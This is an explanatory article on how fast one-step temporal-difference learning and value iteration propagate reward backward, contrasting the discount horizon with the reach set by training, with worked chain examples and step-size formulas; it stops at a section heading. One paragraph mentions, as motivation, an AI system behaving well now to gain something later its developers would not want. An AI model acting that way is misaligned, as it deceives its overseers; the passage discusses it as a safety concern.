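# How fast one-step temporal-difference learning carries reward information backward, and what limits the horizon of a learned value function

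## One-step value learning and the quantity to be estimated

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. Many of its methods depend on a value function, an estimate of how much reward will follow from a given situation. Temporal-difference (TD) learning builds this estimate from experience by correcting each prediction using the one made a moment later. In the one-step form, each correction moves information about a reward back by a single step. If a reward comes a thousand steps after the action that earned it, a long chain of corrections must occur before the reward affects that action's estimated value, and training may end first. How far ahead a learned value function can predict rewards therefore depends on the amount of training as well as the weight its designers gave to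 distant rewards.

Sutton and Barto (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning*, describe the formal setting as a loop in which the agent observes the state of its environment at each time step and picks an action. One step later it receives a reward, which is a single number, and enters a new state. In chess the natural rewards are +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for everything else, so only the last move can earn a nonzero reward. The state must include everything about the past that affects the future; a problem with that property is a Markov decision process. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions, and it gives each state either one action or a probability for each action.

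What the agent tries to maximise is the return, the sum of all later rewards with each one scaled down according to its delay:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 counts for 1 if it arrives on the next step, 0.9 on the step after that, and about 0.39 on the tenth step. Bista (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, calls an agent with γ near zero "short-sighted". Discounting also keeps the sum of rewards finite in tasks that never end.

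The state-value function V(s) is the return an agent can expect from state s if it follows a given policy. The action-value function Q(s, a) is the return it can expect if it first takes action a in state s and then follows the policy. With Q, an agent can compare its actions without knowing where each one leads, which it would need to know if it had only V.

Both versions obey a recursion. Apart from the first reward, the return from one state is just the return from the next state scaled down by γ, so G = r₁ + γG′. Taking averages on both sides gives the Bellman equation, which carries the name of the mathematician Richard Bellman:

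V(s) = E[r + γV(s′)]

Here E is the average over the actions the policy might choose and over the rewards r and next states s′ that might result. The value of a state is the expected reward on the next step plus the expected discounted value of the next state. For the best possible policy the equation becomes Q(s, a) = E[r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′)], because the agent will take the best action available in the next state. In both equations, rewards more than one step away enter only through the value of the next state, which is why information about them moves slowly.

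### Three update rules

A learner starts with wrong values, so the two sides of the Bellman equation disagree. Value iteration, TD(0) and Q-learning all repeatedly move the left side towards the right side. Each update of one state's value is called a backup.

| Method | Update | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Value iteration | V(s) ← maxₐ E[r + γV(s′)] | The probability of every next state and reward, for every state and action |
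| TD(0) | V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)] | One observed step (s, r, s′) taken under the policy whose value is in question |
| Q-learning | Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)] | One observed step (s, a, r, s′), taken under any policy that keeps trying all the actions |

Value iteration is a planning method that computes the value of the best policy without any experience, but it requires a full description of the environment. TD(0) doesn't need that description and learns from steps as they happen, but it learns the value of one fixed policy. Q-learning also learns from individual steps, but it aims to learn the value of the best policy, even while the agent follows a different policy to explore.

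The two sampled methods use a step size α because a single observed step is only one draw from many possibilities. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the TD(0) update as a walk from the old value towards the target r + γV(s′) that shortens the distance by the fraction α. With α = 1, the target replaces the old value. The bracketed gap between the target and the old value is the TD error. It differs from the value error, which is the gap between the estimate and the true value. In the chain below, one of these errors is zero and the other is large in some states.

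Bootstrapping means using the current estimate at the next state as part of the target. Sutton and Barto illustrate it with a commuter who leaves the office expecting a 30-minute drive. Five minutes later, at the car, it is raining, and the forecast for the rest of the trip is 35 minutes. A slow truck then delays the commuter, and the whole trip takes 43 minutes. With α = 1, one-step TD learning changes the forecast for leaving the office from 30 minutes to 40, the total predicted at the car, and can do so without waiting for the trip to end. The truck's delay doesn't affect the office forecast that day. It can affect it only on later trips, through updates to the forecasts in between.

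A Monte Carlo method instead waits until each episode (one complete trip, game or walk) ends, then uses the sum of observed rewards, the Monte Carlo return, as the target for every state along the way. The office forecast would then move straight to 43. Sutton and Barto give several reasons for not always waiting: some episodes are very long, some tasks have no end, and on tasks with random outcomes researchers have usually found that TD methods learn faster than Monte Carlo methods with a constant step size. Sutton (1988) formalised TD learning and traced it to Samuel's checkers program, which adjusted its evaluation of each position using its evaluation of the next.

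### A five-state chain

In a simple example, five states, S1 to S5, lie in a row. The agent has only one action, which moves it one state to the right. The step out of S5 ends the episode and gives a reward of 1, and every other step gives 0. The discount factor γ is 0.9, the learning rate α is 1, and all values start at zero.

With one action and no randomness, there is nothing to average and nothing to maximise over, so value iteration, TD(0) and Q-learning all reduce to the same rule: replace V(s) with r + 0.9 × V(s′). A sweep is one backup of every state. (For methods that learn from samples, it means as many updates as there are states or stored transitions.)

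In the first sweep, S5 gets 1 + 0.9 × 0 = 1, since nothing follows the end of the episode. S4 gets 0 + 0.9 × 0 = 0, because S5 still had a value of 0 when S4 was updated. In the second sweep, S4 gets 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, while S3 stays at 0 because S4 was still 0 when S3 was updated. Each later sweep carries the reward information back one more state in the same way.

| After sweep | S1 | S2 | S3 | S4 | S5 |
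|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.729 | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.6561 | 0.729 | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 |

A sixth sweep changes nothing, because the values now satisfy the Bellman equation everywhere. Only five of the 25 backups in the first five sweeps changed a value. The other twenty either replaced a zero with a zero or recomputed a value that was already correct.

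The table also holds for an agent that walks the chain from S1 to S5 and updates as it goes, with episodes in place of sweeps. It updates S4 before S5, so each walk adds one correct value. Backups in the opposite order, from S5 to S1, would fill the whole row in one pass. *RUDDER* (2018), a paper on delayed rewards, states a general version of this result. If all values start at zero and the only reward comes at the end, the state-action pair i steps before the last one receives its first update no earlier than episode i. *Sequence Compression Speeds Up Credit Assignment in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes the same behaviour as the defect of plain TD(0), which backs up reward information only one step at a time.

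In the row for sweep 2, the TD error at S1 is 0 + 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 0, so the update leaves the value of S1 unchanged, although the value error there is 0.6561. Three of the five values are wrong, but only S3 has a nonzero TD error. A small average TD error is therefore weak evidence that the values are right, and it is even weaker evidence on a long chain.

The same pattern appears in more complicated settings. Sutton and Barto trained Q-learning agents on a maze of 47 states with a reward of 1 for entering the goal, γ = 0.95 and α = 0.1. The first episode took about 1,700 steps of wandering. Halfway through the second, the plain Q-learning agent had a preferred action in only one state, the one next to the goal, and each further episode added one more step to its route. It needed about 25 episodes to perform close to the optimum. Another agent, which stored the transitions it had seen and made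 50 extra updates from them for every real step, needed three episodes. Both agents used the same one-step rule, so how fast they learned depended on the number of updates they made per episode, and only loosely on the amount of experience.

### Two horizons

People who ask how far ahead a value function looks may have either of two distances in mind.

One limit on the horizon comes from the discount. The discount horizon is 1/(1−γ) steps, which is 10 steps at γ = 0.9, 100 at γ = 0.99 and 1,000 at γ = 0.999. Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, call this the effective horizon and note that it is proportional to the delay at which a reward loses half its weight. That delay is roughly 0.7 times the discount horizon, or about seven steps at γ = 0.9. The weight declines gradually, so a reward two or three discount horizons away still counts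 a little. Designers set the discount horizon when they define the value to be estimated, so even a perfectly trained value function has it.

The other distance, the reach, comes from training. It is the greatest distance from a reward at which the learned value is at least half the correct value. Distance is the number of steps up to and including the one that gives the reward, so S5 is at distance 1 and S1 is at distance 5. In the chain, the reach is 1 after one sweep, 2 after two and 5 after five. The correct value is the discounted value, which is 0.6561 for S1, so discounting alone does not shorten the reach.

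The threshold of one half is a convention. It makes no difference in the five-state chain, because with α = 1 each value jumps from zero to its full amount. It matters when α is small and values rise gradually. An agent choosing between exact table entries will follow a value of one millionth as readily as a value of one half, provided the alternatives are worth zero. This is how the maze agent could add a step per episode with α = 0.1. If the estimates are noisy, or a neural network replaces the table, a difference that small is lost, and half the full value is a more sensible threshold.

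The definition also assumes that values start near zero, as they usually do. A state beyond the reach, where no reward information has arrived, keeps its initial value. In one of Sutton and Barto's examples, a random walk, every state starts at 0.5, so such a state stays at 0.5.

Both limits can produce the same behaviour, which is probably why they are easy to confuse. For example, the chain could have a side exit at S2 that pays 0.1 immediately and ends the episode. After three sweeps, the learned value of continuing from S2 is still zero, so an agent that picks the higher value takes the exit. After the fourth sweep, continuing is worth 0.729, so the agent continues. If γ is 0.4 instead, the reward at the end of the chain is worth only 0.4³ = 0.064 from S2, and the agent takes the exit however many sweeps are run. Someone who saw only the agent's choices after three sweeps could not tell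 whether the reward information had yet to reach S2 or the discount was too heavy. More training would distinguish the two cases, as long as the updates still cover the states beyond the exit.

The reach and the discount horizon are independent, so either can be shorter. If the chain has 1,000 states and training stops after 50 sweeps, the reach is 50 steps. At γ = 0.9 this is more than enough, because a reward 50 steps away should be worth only about 0.006. At γ = 0.999 it is far too short, because a reward 100 steps away should be worth about 0.91 but the learned value is still zero. Real training runs always have a limited number of sweeps. With unlimited sweeps, the discount would be the only limit, because each sweep of value iteration multiplies the largest error by at most γ.

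The question for any training run is therefore whether the discount horizon or the reach is shorter. AI safety researchers care about this because a system whose values stop at a short horizon has less reason to carry out long plans, including plans to behave well now in order to gain something later that its developers would not want it to have. If this short-sightedness, or myopia, is to count as a safety property, it matters whether it comes from a discount factor that someone chose or from a training budget that the next run may exceed.

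## Counting sweeps: how far exact value iteration reaches

Value iteration is the easiest of the three methods to analyse because it has no sampling noise and no step size. Each sweep backs up every state at once, using the values from the previous sweep. On the five-state chain, k sweeps gave a reach of k steps. A very similar result holds in any environment, including ones with choices and chance, and the proof is short.

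### Each sweep adds one step

Let V₀ be zero in every state, and let Vₖ be the values after k sweeps. Then Vₖ(s) is the largest expected discounted reward an agent can collect in k steps from s.

The proof is by induction. With no steps left, an agent can collect nothing, which matches V₀ = 0. Suppose the claim holds for k − 1 steps. An agent in s with k steps left takes an action a, receives r and lands in s′ with k − 1 steps left. The most it can expect to collect from there is Vₖ₋₁(s′), which is discounted to γVₖ₋₁(s′) because it comes one step later. So the most it can expect to collect from s is maxₐ E[r + γVₖ₋₁(s′)], which is the formula that sweep k applies to s.

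*CertRL* (2020), which formalises the theory of value iteration in the proof-checking system Coq, credits the result to Bellman. It derives the result without assuming that the best plan always picks the same action in the same state. That assumption would be wrong in general, because the best action can depend on how many steps remain. In the chain with a side exit at S2, for example, the agent was right to take the exit after three sweeps, when it was solving a three-step problem, because the reward at the end was four steps away. Littman, Dean and Kaelbling (2013), in *On the Complexity of Solving Markov Decision Problems*, describe value iteration this way, as solving a one-stage problem, then a two-stage problem, and so on.

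Value iteration stopped before convergence has a hard horizon, whereas discounting reduces the weight of later rewards gradually. After 50 sweeps at γ = 0.99, starting from values of zero, the estimate includes a reward on the fiftieth step at 61% of its size but omits a reward on the fifty-first.

The horizon also moves with the agent. If training stops after 50 sweeps and the agent then acts on its Q-values, it behaves in every new state as if 50 steps remained. A reward 60 steps away doesn't influence its choices, but it will if the agent happens to move ten steps closer.

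A designer can also impose such a horizon deliberately. De Asis, Chan and colleagues (2019), in *Fixed-Horizon Temporal Difference Methods for Stable Reinforcement Learning*, train a separate value function for each horizon in a chosen set. The function for h steps bootstraps from the function for h − 1 steps or fewer, so the longest horizon stays the same however long training runs. Ordinary value iteration overwrites the (k − 1)-step values with the k-step values, so its horizon grows with every sweep.

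### How many sweeps are enough

RL Theory, a set of online lecture notes, shows by summing a geometric series that if all rewards lie between 0 and 1, the discounted rewards after the first k steps add up to at most γᵏ/(1−γ). By the k-step equivalence, values that start at zero are at most this far below the true values after k sweeps.

A second argument covers any starting values. Write TV for the result of applying one sweep to V, and ‖U − V‖ for the largest gap between two sets of values U and V in any state. For a given state and action, the backups from U and from V contain the same reward. They differ only by γ times the average gap at the next state, which is at most γ‖U − V‖. Choosing the best action on each side can't widen this, because if every option lies within some distance of its counterpart, the two maxima do too. Hence

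‖TU − TV‖ ≤ γ‖U − V‖

Mathematicians call such an operation a contraction. The optimal values V* satisfy the Bellman equation, so a sweep leaves them unchanged. Putting V* in place of U and repeating the argument k times gives

‖Vₖ − V*‖ ≤ γᵏ‖V₀ − V*‖

If the values start at zero, the initial error is the largest true value in absolute size. After k sweeps, the error is at most γᵏ times that, so k = ln(1/ε)/ln(1/γ) sweeps are enough to reduce it to a fraction ε of its initial size.

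| Largest error, as a share of the largest true value | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 | γ = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7 | 69 | 693 |
| 10% | 22 | 229 | 2,301 |
| 1% | 44 | 458 | 4,603 |
| 0.1% | 66 | 687 | 6,904 |

For γ near 1, ln(1/γ) is close to 1−γ, so an accuracy of 1% takes about ln 100 ≈ 4.6 discount horizons. The formula doesn't depend on the number of states, although the computation per sweep does. If rewards are at most 1, values can be as large as 1/(1−γ), so an absolute error target takes more sweeps. Reducing the error to at most 0.01 takes about 66 sweeps at γ = 0.9, 916 at 0.99 and 11,500 at 0.999.

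The percentages in the table are relative to the largest true value, so a state's estimate can meet the guarantee and still be 100% wrong. On a chain of 1,000 states with a single reward at the end and γ = 0.9, 44 sweeps leave 956 states at zero. The guarantee still holds because the true value of each of those states is less than 1% of the value next to the reward. After k sweeps, the largest error on such a chain is the true value of the state nearest the reward that is still at zero, which is exactly γᵏ times the largest value. The general bound therefore can't be improved without further assumptions about the environment.

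Comparing the number of sweeps with the discount horizon shows roughly which one limits the value function's reach. With fewer sweeps than one discount horizon, the value function misses rewards that the discount would still have counted at more than a third of their size. With five discount horizons' worth of sweeps, the rewards it misses would have counted at less than 1% of their size, so the discount sets the limit for most purposes. Between these two points, both limits matter.

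### From wrong values to wrong choices

An agent following the greedy policy picks the action that looks best according to its values. If those values are off by at most ε, the greedy policy can lose at most 2γε/(1−γ) in reward in any state, a bound that RL Theory's *Value Iteration and Our First Lower Bound* credits to Singh and Yee (1994).

Szepesvári (2023), in *Dynamic Programming*, has a short proof. Let π be the greedy policy for V, let Vπ be the true value of following π, and let Tπ be a sweep that uses the actions of π instead of the best ones. Since π is greedy for V, TV and TπV are the same. The loss can then be split in two:

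V* − Vπ = (TV* − TV) + (TπV − TπVπ)

The first bracket is at most γε, by the contraction. If L is the largest loss in any state, the second is at most γ‖V − Vπ‖ ≤ γ(ε + L). Adding the two gives L ≤ 2γε + γL, and rearranging gives the bound.

The factor 2γ/(1−γ) is 18 at γ = 0.9, 198 at 0.99 and 1,998 at 0.999. It is large because an agent that makes a slightly wrong choice in one state may keep making such choices forever. At γ = 0.99, values accurate to 1% guarantee only that the loss is less than twice the largest true value. If no reward is negative, that guarantee is uninformative, because the loss can never exceed the largest true value. Guaranteeing a loss of at most 1% of the largest true value takes about 71, 984 and 12,200 sweeps at the three discount factors.

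These are worst cases, but some examples come fairly close to them in the number of sweeps. Littman and colleagues describe a choice between two actions. The first costs γ²/(1−γ) at once and nothing afterwards, while the second costs nothing at first and then 1 on every later step. At γ = 0.99 the discounted totals are 98.01 and 99, so the first action is better. Starting from zero, value iteration selects the second action until about sweep 458, even though information about its later costs reaches the first state on the second sweep. The remaining sweeps add up small costs until their sum exceeds 98.01.

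Feinberg and He (2020), in *Strong Polynomiality of the Value Iteration Algorithm for Computing Nearly Optimal Policies*, discuss a case that can take even more sweeps. At a discount factor of only 0.5, an agent chooses between a stream of rewards worth exactly 1 in total and a single reward just below 1. The closer the single reward is to 1, the more sweeps value iteration needs before it switches to the stream, with no upper limit.

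However, the first mistake wastes only about 1% of the total cost, and the second loses only the tiny amount by which the payment falls short of 1. This is why Feinberg and He can prove that finding a nearly optimal policy takes a bounded number of sweeps even where finding an exactly optimal one doesn't. A single large reward far away is more troublesome, because the agent can ignore it completely until one particular sweep.

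### A near reward or a far one

Suppose an agent has two actions in its starting state. The near action gives a reward of 1 on the first transition and ends the episode. The far action leads into a corridor of 19 states with no choices to make, and the step out of the last state, the twentieth transition, gives a reward of 10. At γ = 0.95, the discount horizon is 20 steps and the far action is worth 10 × 0.95¹⁹ ≈ 3.77, so the agent should take it.

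All Q-values start at zero. The first sweep gives the near action its correct value of 1 and the last corridor state its correct value of 10. The second sweep gives 9.5 to the state before that. Sweep 19 gives 3.97 to the first corridor state, and sweep 20 gives 3.77 to the far action. From sweep 1 to sweep 19, the far action's value is still 0, so the agent takes the near reward and loses 2.77 in discounted return per episode. Sweeps 2 to 19 correct eighteen corridor values, but the agent's choice changes only after sweep 20.

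As with the side exit, a heavier discount would lead to the same choice. Here any γ below about 0.886 would be enough, because 10γ¹⁹ would then be less than 1.

The initial values can reverse this result. Suppose every non-terminal value starts at 10 instead, while the end of the episode keeps its value of 0. After one sweep, the near action has a value of 1 + 0.95 × 0 = 1 because it ends the episode, and the far action has a value of 0 + 0.95 × 10 = 9.5. The agent therefore prefers the far action 19 sweeps before information about the far reward can reach that choice.

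| After sweep | Near action | Far action, values started at 0 | Far action, values started at 10 | Far action, values started at 10, corridor empty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 9.50 | 9.50 |
| 10 | 1 | 0 | 5.99 | 5.99 |
| 19 | 1 | 0 | 3.77 | 3.77 |
| 20 | 1 | 3.77 | 3.77 | 0 |

The last column shows what happens if there is no reward at the end of the corridor. Up to sweep 19, the estimates are identical to those in the column before it, so the agent would have walked down an empty corridor just as readily. Its good choice in the third case was luck. (It is also a coincidence that the estimate is already correct at sweep 19, because the initial value of 10 happens to equal the reward.)

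The k-step equivalence holds for any starting values if we add one term. Vₖ(s) is then the best return an agent can get from s if it collects rewards for k steps and then receives a final reward of V₀ for the state it has reached, discounted by γᵏ. Feinberg and He define their finite-horizon problem this way. *Stabilizing Value Iteration with and without Approximation Errors* (2014) uses the same correspondence in control theory, where the initial guess becomes the terminal cost. The initial values therefore act as an assumption about everything beyond the horizon, and their influence shrinks by a factor of γ with each sweep.

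The initial values can produce odd behaviour as they fade. If the non-terminal values start at 2, the agent prefers the far action for the first 13 sweeps, because 2 × 0.95ᵏ is still above 1. It switches to the near action at sweep 14 and back to the far one at sweep 20, when the real reward reaches the far action's value. Anyone who looked only at sweeps 10 and 15 would think that training had made the agent more short-sighted.

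The first choice depends on how the initial values differ between states. Adding the same constant to all of them, including the end state's, would change every backup by the same amount, so the first choice would stay the same. Starting at 10 made a difference because the near action led to the only state whose value stayed at 0.

With starting values like these, a state can hold at least half of its correct value before any reward information reaches it, so the half-value definition of reach fails. A safer test is to change the distant reward and see whether the estimate changes too. In the table, the last two columns first differ at sweep 20, so by this test the starting values don't affect how far reward information has travelled, though they do affect what the agent does. A value function copied from an earlier training run, for example, already reflects rewards as far away as that run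 had carried them, so counting only the new run's sweeps would underestimate its horizon.

### Why combining past sweeps doesn't extend the reach

Adding momentum, averaging past results or extrapolating from them can't carry reward information along a chain any faster than plain value iteration, though these methods speed up slow iterations in many areas of computing. *A First-Order Approach To Accelerated Value Iteration* (Goyal and Grand-Clément, 2019) constructed environments in which a large class of such methods does no better than plain value iteration as long as there are fewer iterations than states. *Accelerating Value Iteration with Anchoring* (Lee and Ryu, 2023) later sharpened the bound.

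The class contains every method whose next iterate is the starting point plus a weighted sum of the changes TU − U that a sweep would make to earlier iterates U. The weights can be any numbers, including negative ones. The class includes plain value iteration and partial updates with a fixed step size.

Lee and Ryu use a chain with one action, in which the last step before a resting state gives a reward of 1 and every other step gives 0. If all values start at zero, the first sweep would change only the state next to the resting state, so only that state can be nonzero in the first iterate. A sweep from that iterate can change only the two states nearest the resting state, so any weighted sum of the changes so far is zero everywhere else. By induction, the state k + 1 steps from the resting state still has an estimated value of zero after k iterations, whatever the weights. Its true value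 is γᵏ, so the value error is at least γᵏ.

In any environment, not just the chain, if values start at zero, a state that can't reach a reward within k steps will still have a value of zero after k iterations. The chain is the worst case because it has the longest distances for its number of states. If an environment has a million states but each is within ten steps of every reward, ten sweeps carry some information about every reward to every state.

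A method can avoid the bound by backing up states one at a time in a favourable order, or by solving the Bellman equation directly as a system of linear equations when the policy is fixed. Lee and Ryu note that an algorithm outside the class might beat the bound, and that optimisation researchers have broken similar bounds by dropping conditions that had seemed harmless.

### What anchoring improves

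Lee and Ryu also found a method that does beat plain value iteration, though by a different measure. Their anchored value iteration mixes each new sweep with the starting values:

Uₖ = βₖU₀ + (1 − βₖ)TUₖ₋₁

The weight βₖ is 1/(1 + γ⁻² + γ⁻⁴ + … + γ⁻²ᵏ), so the pull towards the starting point weakens with each iteration. At γ = 1, βₖ is 1/(k + 1).

Anchoring improves the guarantee on the Bellman error, which is the largest amount by which one more sweep would change any value, or equivalently the largest expected TD error over all states. When γ is near 1, the standard bound for plain value iteration barely falls for many sweeps, whereas the bound for the anchored version falls roughly as 2/(k + 1) after k sweeps. After 100 sweeps at γ = 0.999, the bound is about 1.81 times the initial value error for plain value iteration and 0.021 times for the anchored version. The anchored rate is within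 a factor of four of the best possible for this class of methods, at least when the first sweep would not raise some values and lower others. Starting with all values at zero meets this condition if no rewards are negative.

The chain shows where the improvement comes from. At γ = 1, every state's true value is 1. After nine plain sweeps, the nine states nearest the reward have value 1 and the rest have 0. The Bellman error is 1, because the next sweep would raise the tenth state from 0 to 1. After nine anchored sweeps, the values nearest the reward are 0.9, 0.8 and so on down to 0.1, and the tenth state is at 0. A plain sweep would now raise each of these ten values by 0.1. Anchoring spreads the drop from 1 to 0 over ten equal steps, so the Bellman error is 0.1 instead of 1.

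Information has not travelled any further, though. The tenth state is at zero in both cases, and the nine states before it are now less accurate. By the half-value definition, the reach has dropped from nine steps to five. Lee and Ryu state that, in general, their method has better guarantees than value iteration for the Bellman error but not for the distance to the correct values. Their method is also useful at γ = 1, where plain value iteration may never converge, but the anchored version converges to a solution if one exists, under the same condition on the starting values.

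Even the largest TD error, then, can fall tenfold while the values get worse. Anyone estimating a horizon should measure the values themselves.

### When differences between values settle early

An agent that compares its options needs only the differences between values, and these can become accurate long before the values do. Suppose each step from state A gives a reward of 1, each step from state B gives 0, and from either state the agent moves to A or B with equal probability. At γ = 0.99, the true values are 50.5 for A and 49.5 for B. After one sweep from zero, the estimates are 1 and 0. Both are 49.5 too low, but their difference is already exactly right, and it stays right through the hundreds of sweeps it takes before the estimates get close to the true values.

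A sweep replaces the error in each state with γ times an average of the errors in the states that may follow, so states that tend to lead to the same places end up with similar errors. The span of a set of values, which is the largest minus the smallest, measures how similar they are. Feinberg and He use a known result that the span of the changes between sweeps shrinks by a factor of γ times a second number between 0 and 1. This number depends on how much the possible next states overlap for the two state-action pairs that have least in common. It is 0 in the example with A and B. If all transitions are certain, it is 1 whenever any two of them lead to different states, so there is no gain over γ alone.

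Two papers from 2025 extended this to environments where some states share no next states but paths from them eventually mix. *Geometric Re-Analysis of Classical MDP Solving Algorithms* (Mustafin, Pakharev and colleagues, 2025) showed that over N sweeps the span of the value error shrinks by γᴺ times an extra factor below 1. N is the number of steps after which, under the optimal policy, every state has some chance of leading to every other. With n states, it can be as large as n² − 2n + 2. The result requires a single optimal policy under which the agent can get from every state to every other (irreducibility) and doesn't return to states on a fixed cycle (aperiodicity). If A always led to B and B always led to A, the two errors would swap places and shrink by γ each sweep, without the extra factor.

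Mustafin, Sheng and Baumann (2025), in *Revisiting Value Iteration*, relaxed the first of these conditions. The optimal policy must still be unique and aperiodic, but it may pass through some states only temporarily, as long as it always ends up in the same recurring group of states. They proved a similar gain over n² sweeps. They also ran value iteration on a nine-state example and a random ten-state environment, with discount factors from 0.8 to 0.999. In both, the span kept shrinking at a steady rate even as γ approached 1, where the standard bound guarantees hardly any progress.

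This result is compatible with *Optimal Non-Asymptotic Rates of Value Iteration for Average-Reward MDPs* (Lee and Ryu, 2025), though the two appear to conflict. Lee and Ryu proved that for undiscounted problems judged by average reward per step, the error can shrink no faster than about 1/k after k sweeps, and their example satisfies the conditions of *Revisiting Value Iteration*. However, their lower bound applies only while there have been fewer sweeps than states, and it uses the largest error instead of the span. During that period, as Mustafin, Sheng and Baumann acknowledge, information from one end of the chain can't have reached the other.

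That early period matters most for reach. On a chain of 1,000 states, the new guarantee first applies after a million sweeps, whereas plain value iteration has every value exactly right after 1,000. The paper describes its bound as conservative, and its experiments suggest that real gains come much sooner in environments with plenty of random mixing. In those environments, a count based on γᵏ can greatly overestimate how many sweeps an agent needs to choose well. When the reward lies at the end of a long corridor, as in the near-or-far choice, there is no mixing, so the agent needs one sweep for every step.

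## Correcting for the step size

The sweep counts so far assume that each update replaces the old value with its target. Learners that work from samples instead use a step size α below 1 to average out noise. The appendix of *RUDDER* shows that if the samples come from a fixed distribution, the variance of the estimate settles at α/(2−α) times the variance of one sample, which is about 5% at α = 0.1. A step size below 1 also slows the backward movement of reward information, and on a chain a short formula gives the exact delay.

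### A formula for the chain

Take a deterministic chain like the five-state one, but of any length, with all values starting at zero. The correct value at distance d is γ^(d−1), and sweep k does the following:

Vₖ(1) = (1 − α)Vₖ₋₁(1) + α

Vₖ(d) = (1 − α)Vₖ₋₁(d) + αγVₖ₋₁(d − 1) for d > 1

Let pₖ(d) be the share of the correct value that the state at distance d holds after k sweeps, so pₖ(d) = Vₖ(d)/γ^(d−1). Dividing both lines by γ^(d−1) removes the discount, and setting pₖ(0) = 1 merges them into one:

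pₖ(d) = (1 − α)pₖ₋₁(d) + αpₖ₋₁(d − 1)

This share equals the probability of getting at least d successes in k independent trials, if each trial succeeds with probability α. The proof is by induction on k. With no trials there are no successes, which matches the starting values of zero. Now suppose the claim holds for k − 1. There are two ways to get at least d successes in k trials. Either the last trial fails and the others include at least d successes, or the last trial succeeds and the others include at least d − 1. The probabilities of these two cases are the two terms on the right-hand side. Therefore

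Vₖ(d) = γ^(d−1) × P(at least d successes in k trials)

The number of successes follows a binomial distribution, whose median is αk rounded up or down. The reach ends where the share drops below one half, so the reach is within one step of αk. With α = 1, it is k, as in value iteration. With α = 0.1, a reach of 100 steps takes about 1,000 sweeps. As before, the same results hold for episodes instead of sweeps if the agent walks the chain.

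At α = 0.1, the state next to the reward reaches half its final value in 7 sweeps, the state before it in 17 and the one before that in 27. Each additional state adds about ten sweeps because its target is still rising while its value is being updated.

A small step size also blurs the hard horizon of value iteration. After 500 sweeps with α = 0.1, the reach is 50 steps, but the values fall off gradually around it:

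| Distance from the reward | Share of the correct value after 500 sweeps at α = 0.1 |
|---|---|
| 30 | over 99.9% |
| 40 | 94% |
| 50 | 52% |
| 60 | 8% |
| 70 | 0.3% |

The width of this edge is the standard deviation of the number of successes, √(kα(1−α)), which is 6.7 steps here. It grows with the square root of the reach, so on long chains the edge is narrow compared with the distance covered. At distance 100, the share rises from 10% at about sweep 880 to 90% at about sweep 1,120.

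How much the blur matters depends on the decision. In the earlier choice between a reward of 1 now and a reward of 10 on the twentieth step, value iteration switched to the far reward at sweep 20. With α = 0.1, the sum rule suggests a switch at sweep 200, but the agent switches at about sweep 170. The far action is worth 3.77 when fully learned, and its estimate has to reach only 27% of that to exceed the near action's value.

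The formula also extends beyond chains. A sweep with step size α produces a weighted average of the old values, with weight 1 − α, and the result of a full sweep, with weight α. If the policy is fixed and each update uses the true average over next states, k such sweeps produce a weighted average of the results of 0, 1, 2, …, k full sweeps, with binomial probabilities as the weights. So k sweeps at step size α have roughly the same effect as αk full sweeps.

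When the agent also chooses the best action, this average is no longer exact, but the bound on the largest error changes in the same way. Each sweep multiplies that error by at most 1 − α(1−γ) instead of γ. At γ = 0.99, the error is guaranteed to fall to 1% of its initial size within about 4,600 sweeps at α = 0.1, compared with 458 at α = 1.

### Adding up the step sizes

Many training runs change the step size as they go. The induction still works if trial j succeeds with its own probability αⱼ, the step size in sweep j, and the median number of successes is still within one of the mean. The reach after k sweeps is therefore close to the sum of the step sizes, α₁ + α₂ + … + αₖ.

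For example, a common schedule starts at η and falls linearly to zero at the end of the run. Its step sizes add up to half of what a constant η would give, so it halves the reach for the same number of sweeps. *Sharp asymptotic theory for Q-learning with LDTZ learning rate and its generalization* studies this schedule as an alternative to a constant step size, which leaves a persistent error, and to one that decays as a power of time, which can be extremely slow; halving the reach is a modest drawback compared with either.

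If the step sizes have a finite sum, the reach is limited no matter how long training continues. For example, if α starts at 0.1 and shrinks by 1% each sweep, the step sizes sum to 10, so the reach stops at about ten steps. Restarting the schedule from 0.1 adds about ten more steps.

Watkins and Dayan (1992) proved in *Q-Learning* that Q-learning converges. Textbook versions of the theorem require the step sizes to have an infinite sum and their squares to have a finite sum. On a chain, the infinite sum means that the reach must be able to grow without limit. The condition on the squares serves to average out noise.

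The schedule 1/k satisfies both conditions and makes each estimate the plain average of all its past targets. But its sum grows only like ln k, so a reach of d steps needs on the order of eᵈ sweeps, and each extra step multiplies the training needed by about 2.7. The formula gives 2 sweeps for a reach of 2, 7 for a reach of 3, 21 for a reach of 4 and about 190 million for a reach of 20.

A step size of 1/k makes each state's value a plain average of its targets, so early targets count as much as later, better ones. Most states receive targets of zero, or close to it, until reward information arrives. A state can therefore hold half its correct value only once good targets have outnumbered or outweighed the bad. The next state back receives good targets only after this happens, and then needs enough of them to outweigh an even longer run of bad ones.

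A step-size schedule of 1/k^ω, with ω between 0 and 1, gives more weight to recent targets. The sum of the first k step sizes grows roughly like k^(1−ω)/(1−ω), so the number of sweeps needed grows as a power of the distance from the reward.

| Step size in sweep k | Sweeps for a reach of 10 | Sweeps for a reach of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 100 |
| 0.1 | about 100 | about 1,000 |
| 1/k^0.6 | about 46 | about 10,500 |
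| 1/k^0.8 | about 180 | about 3.9 million |
| 1/k | about 8,700 | about 10⁴³ |

### The same gap in general environments

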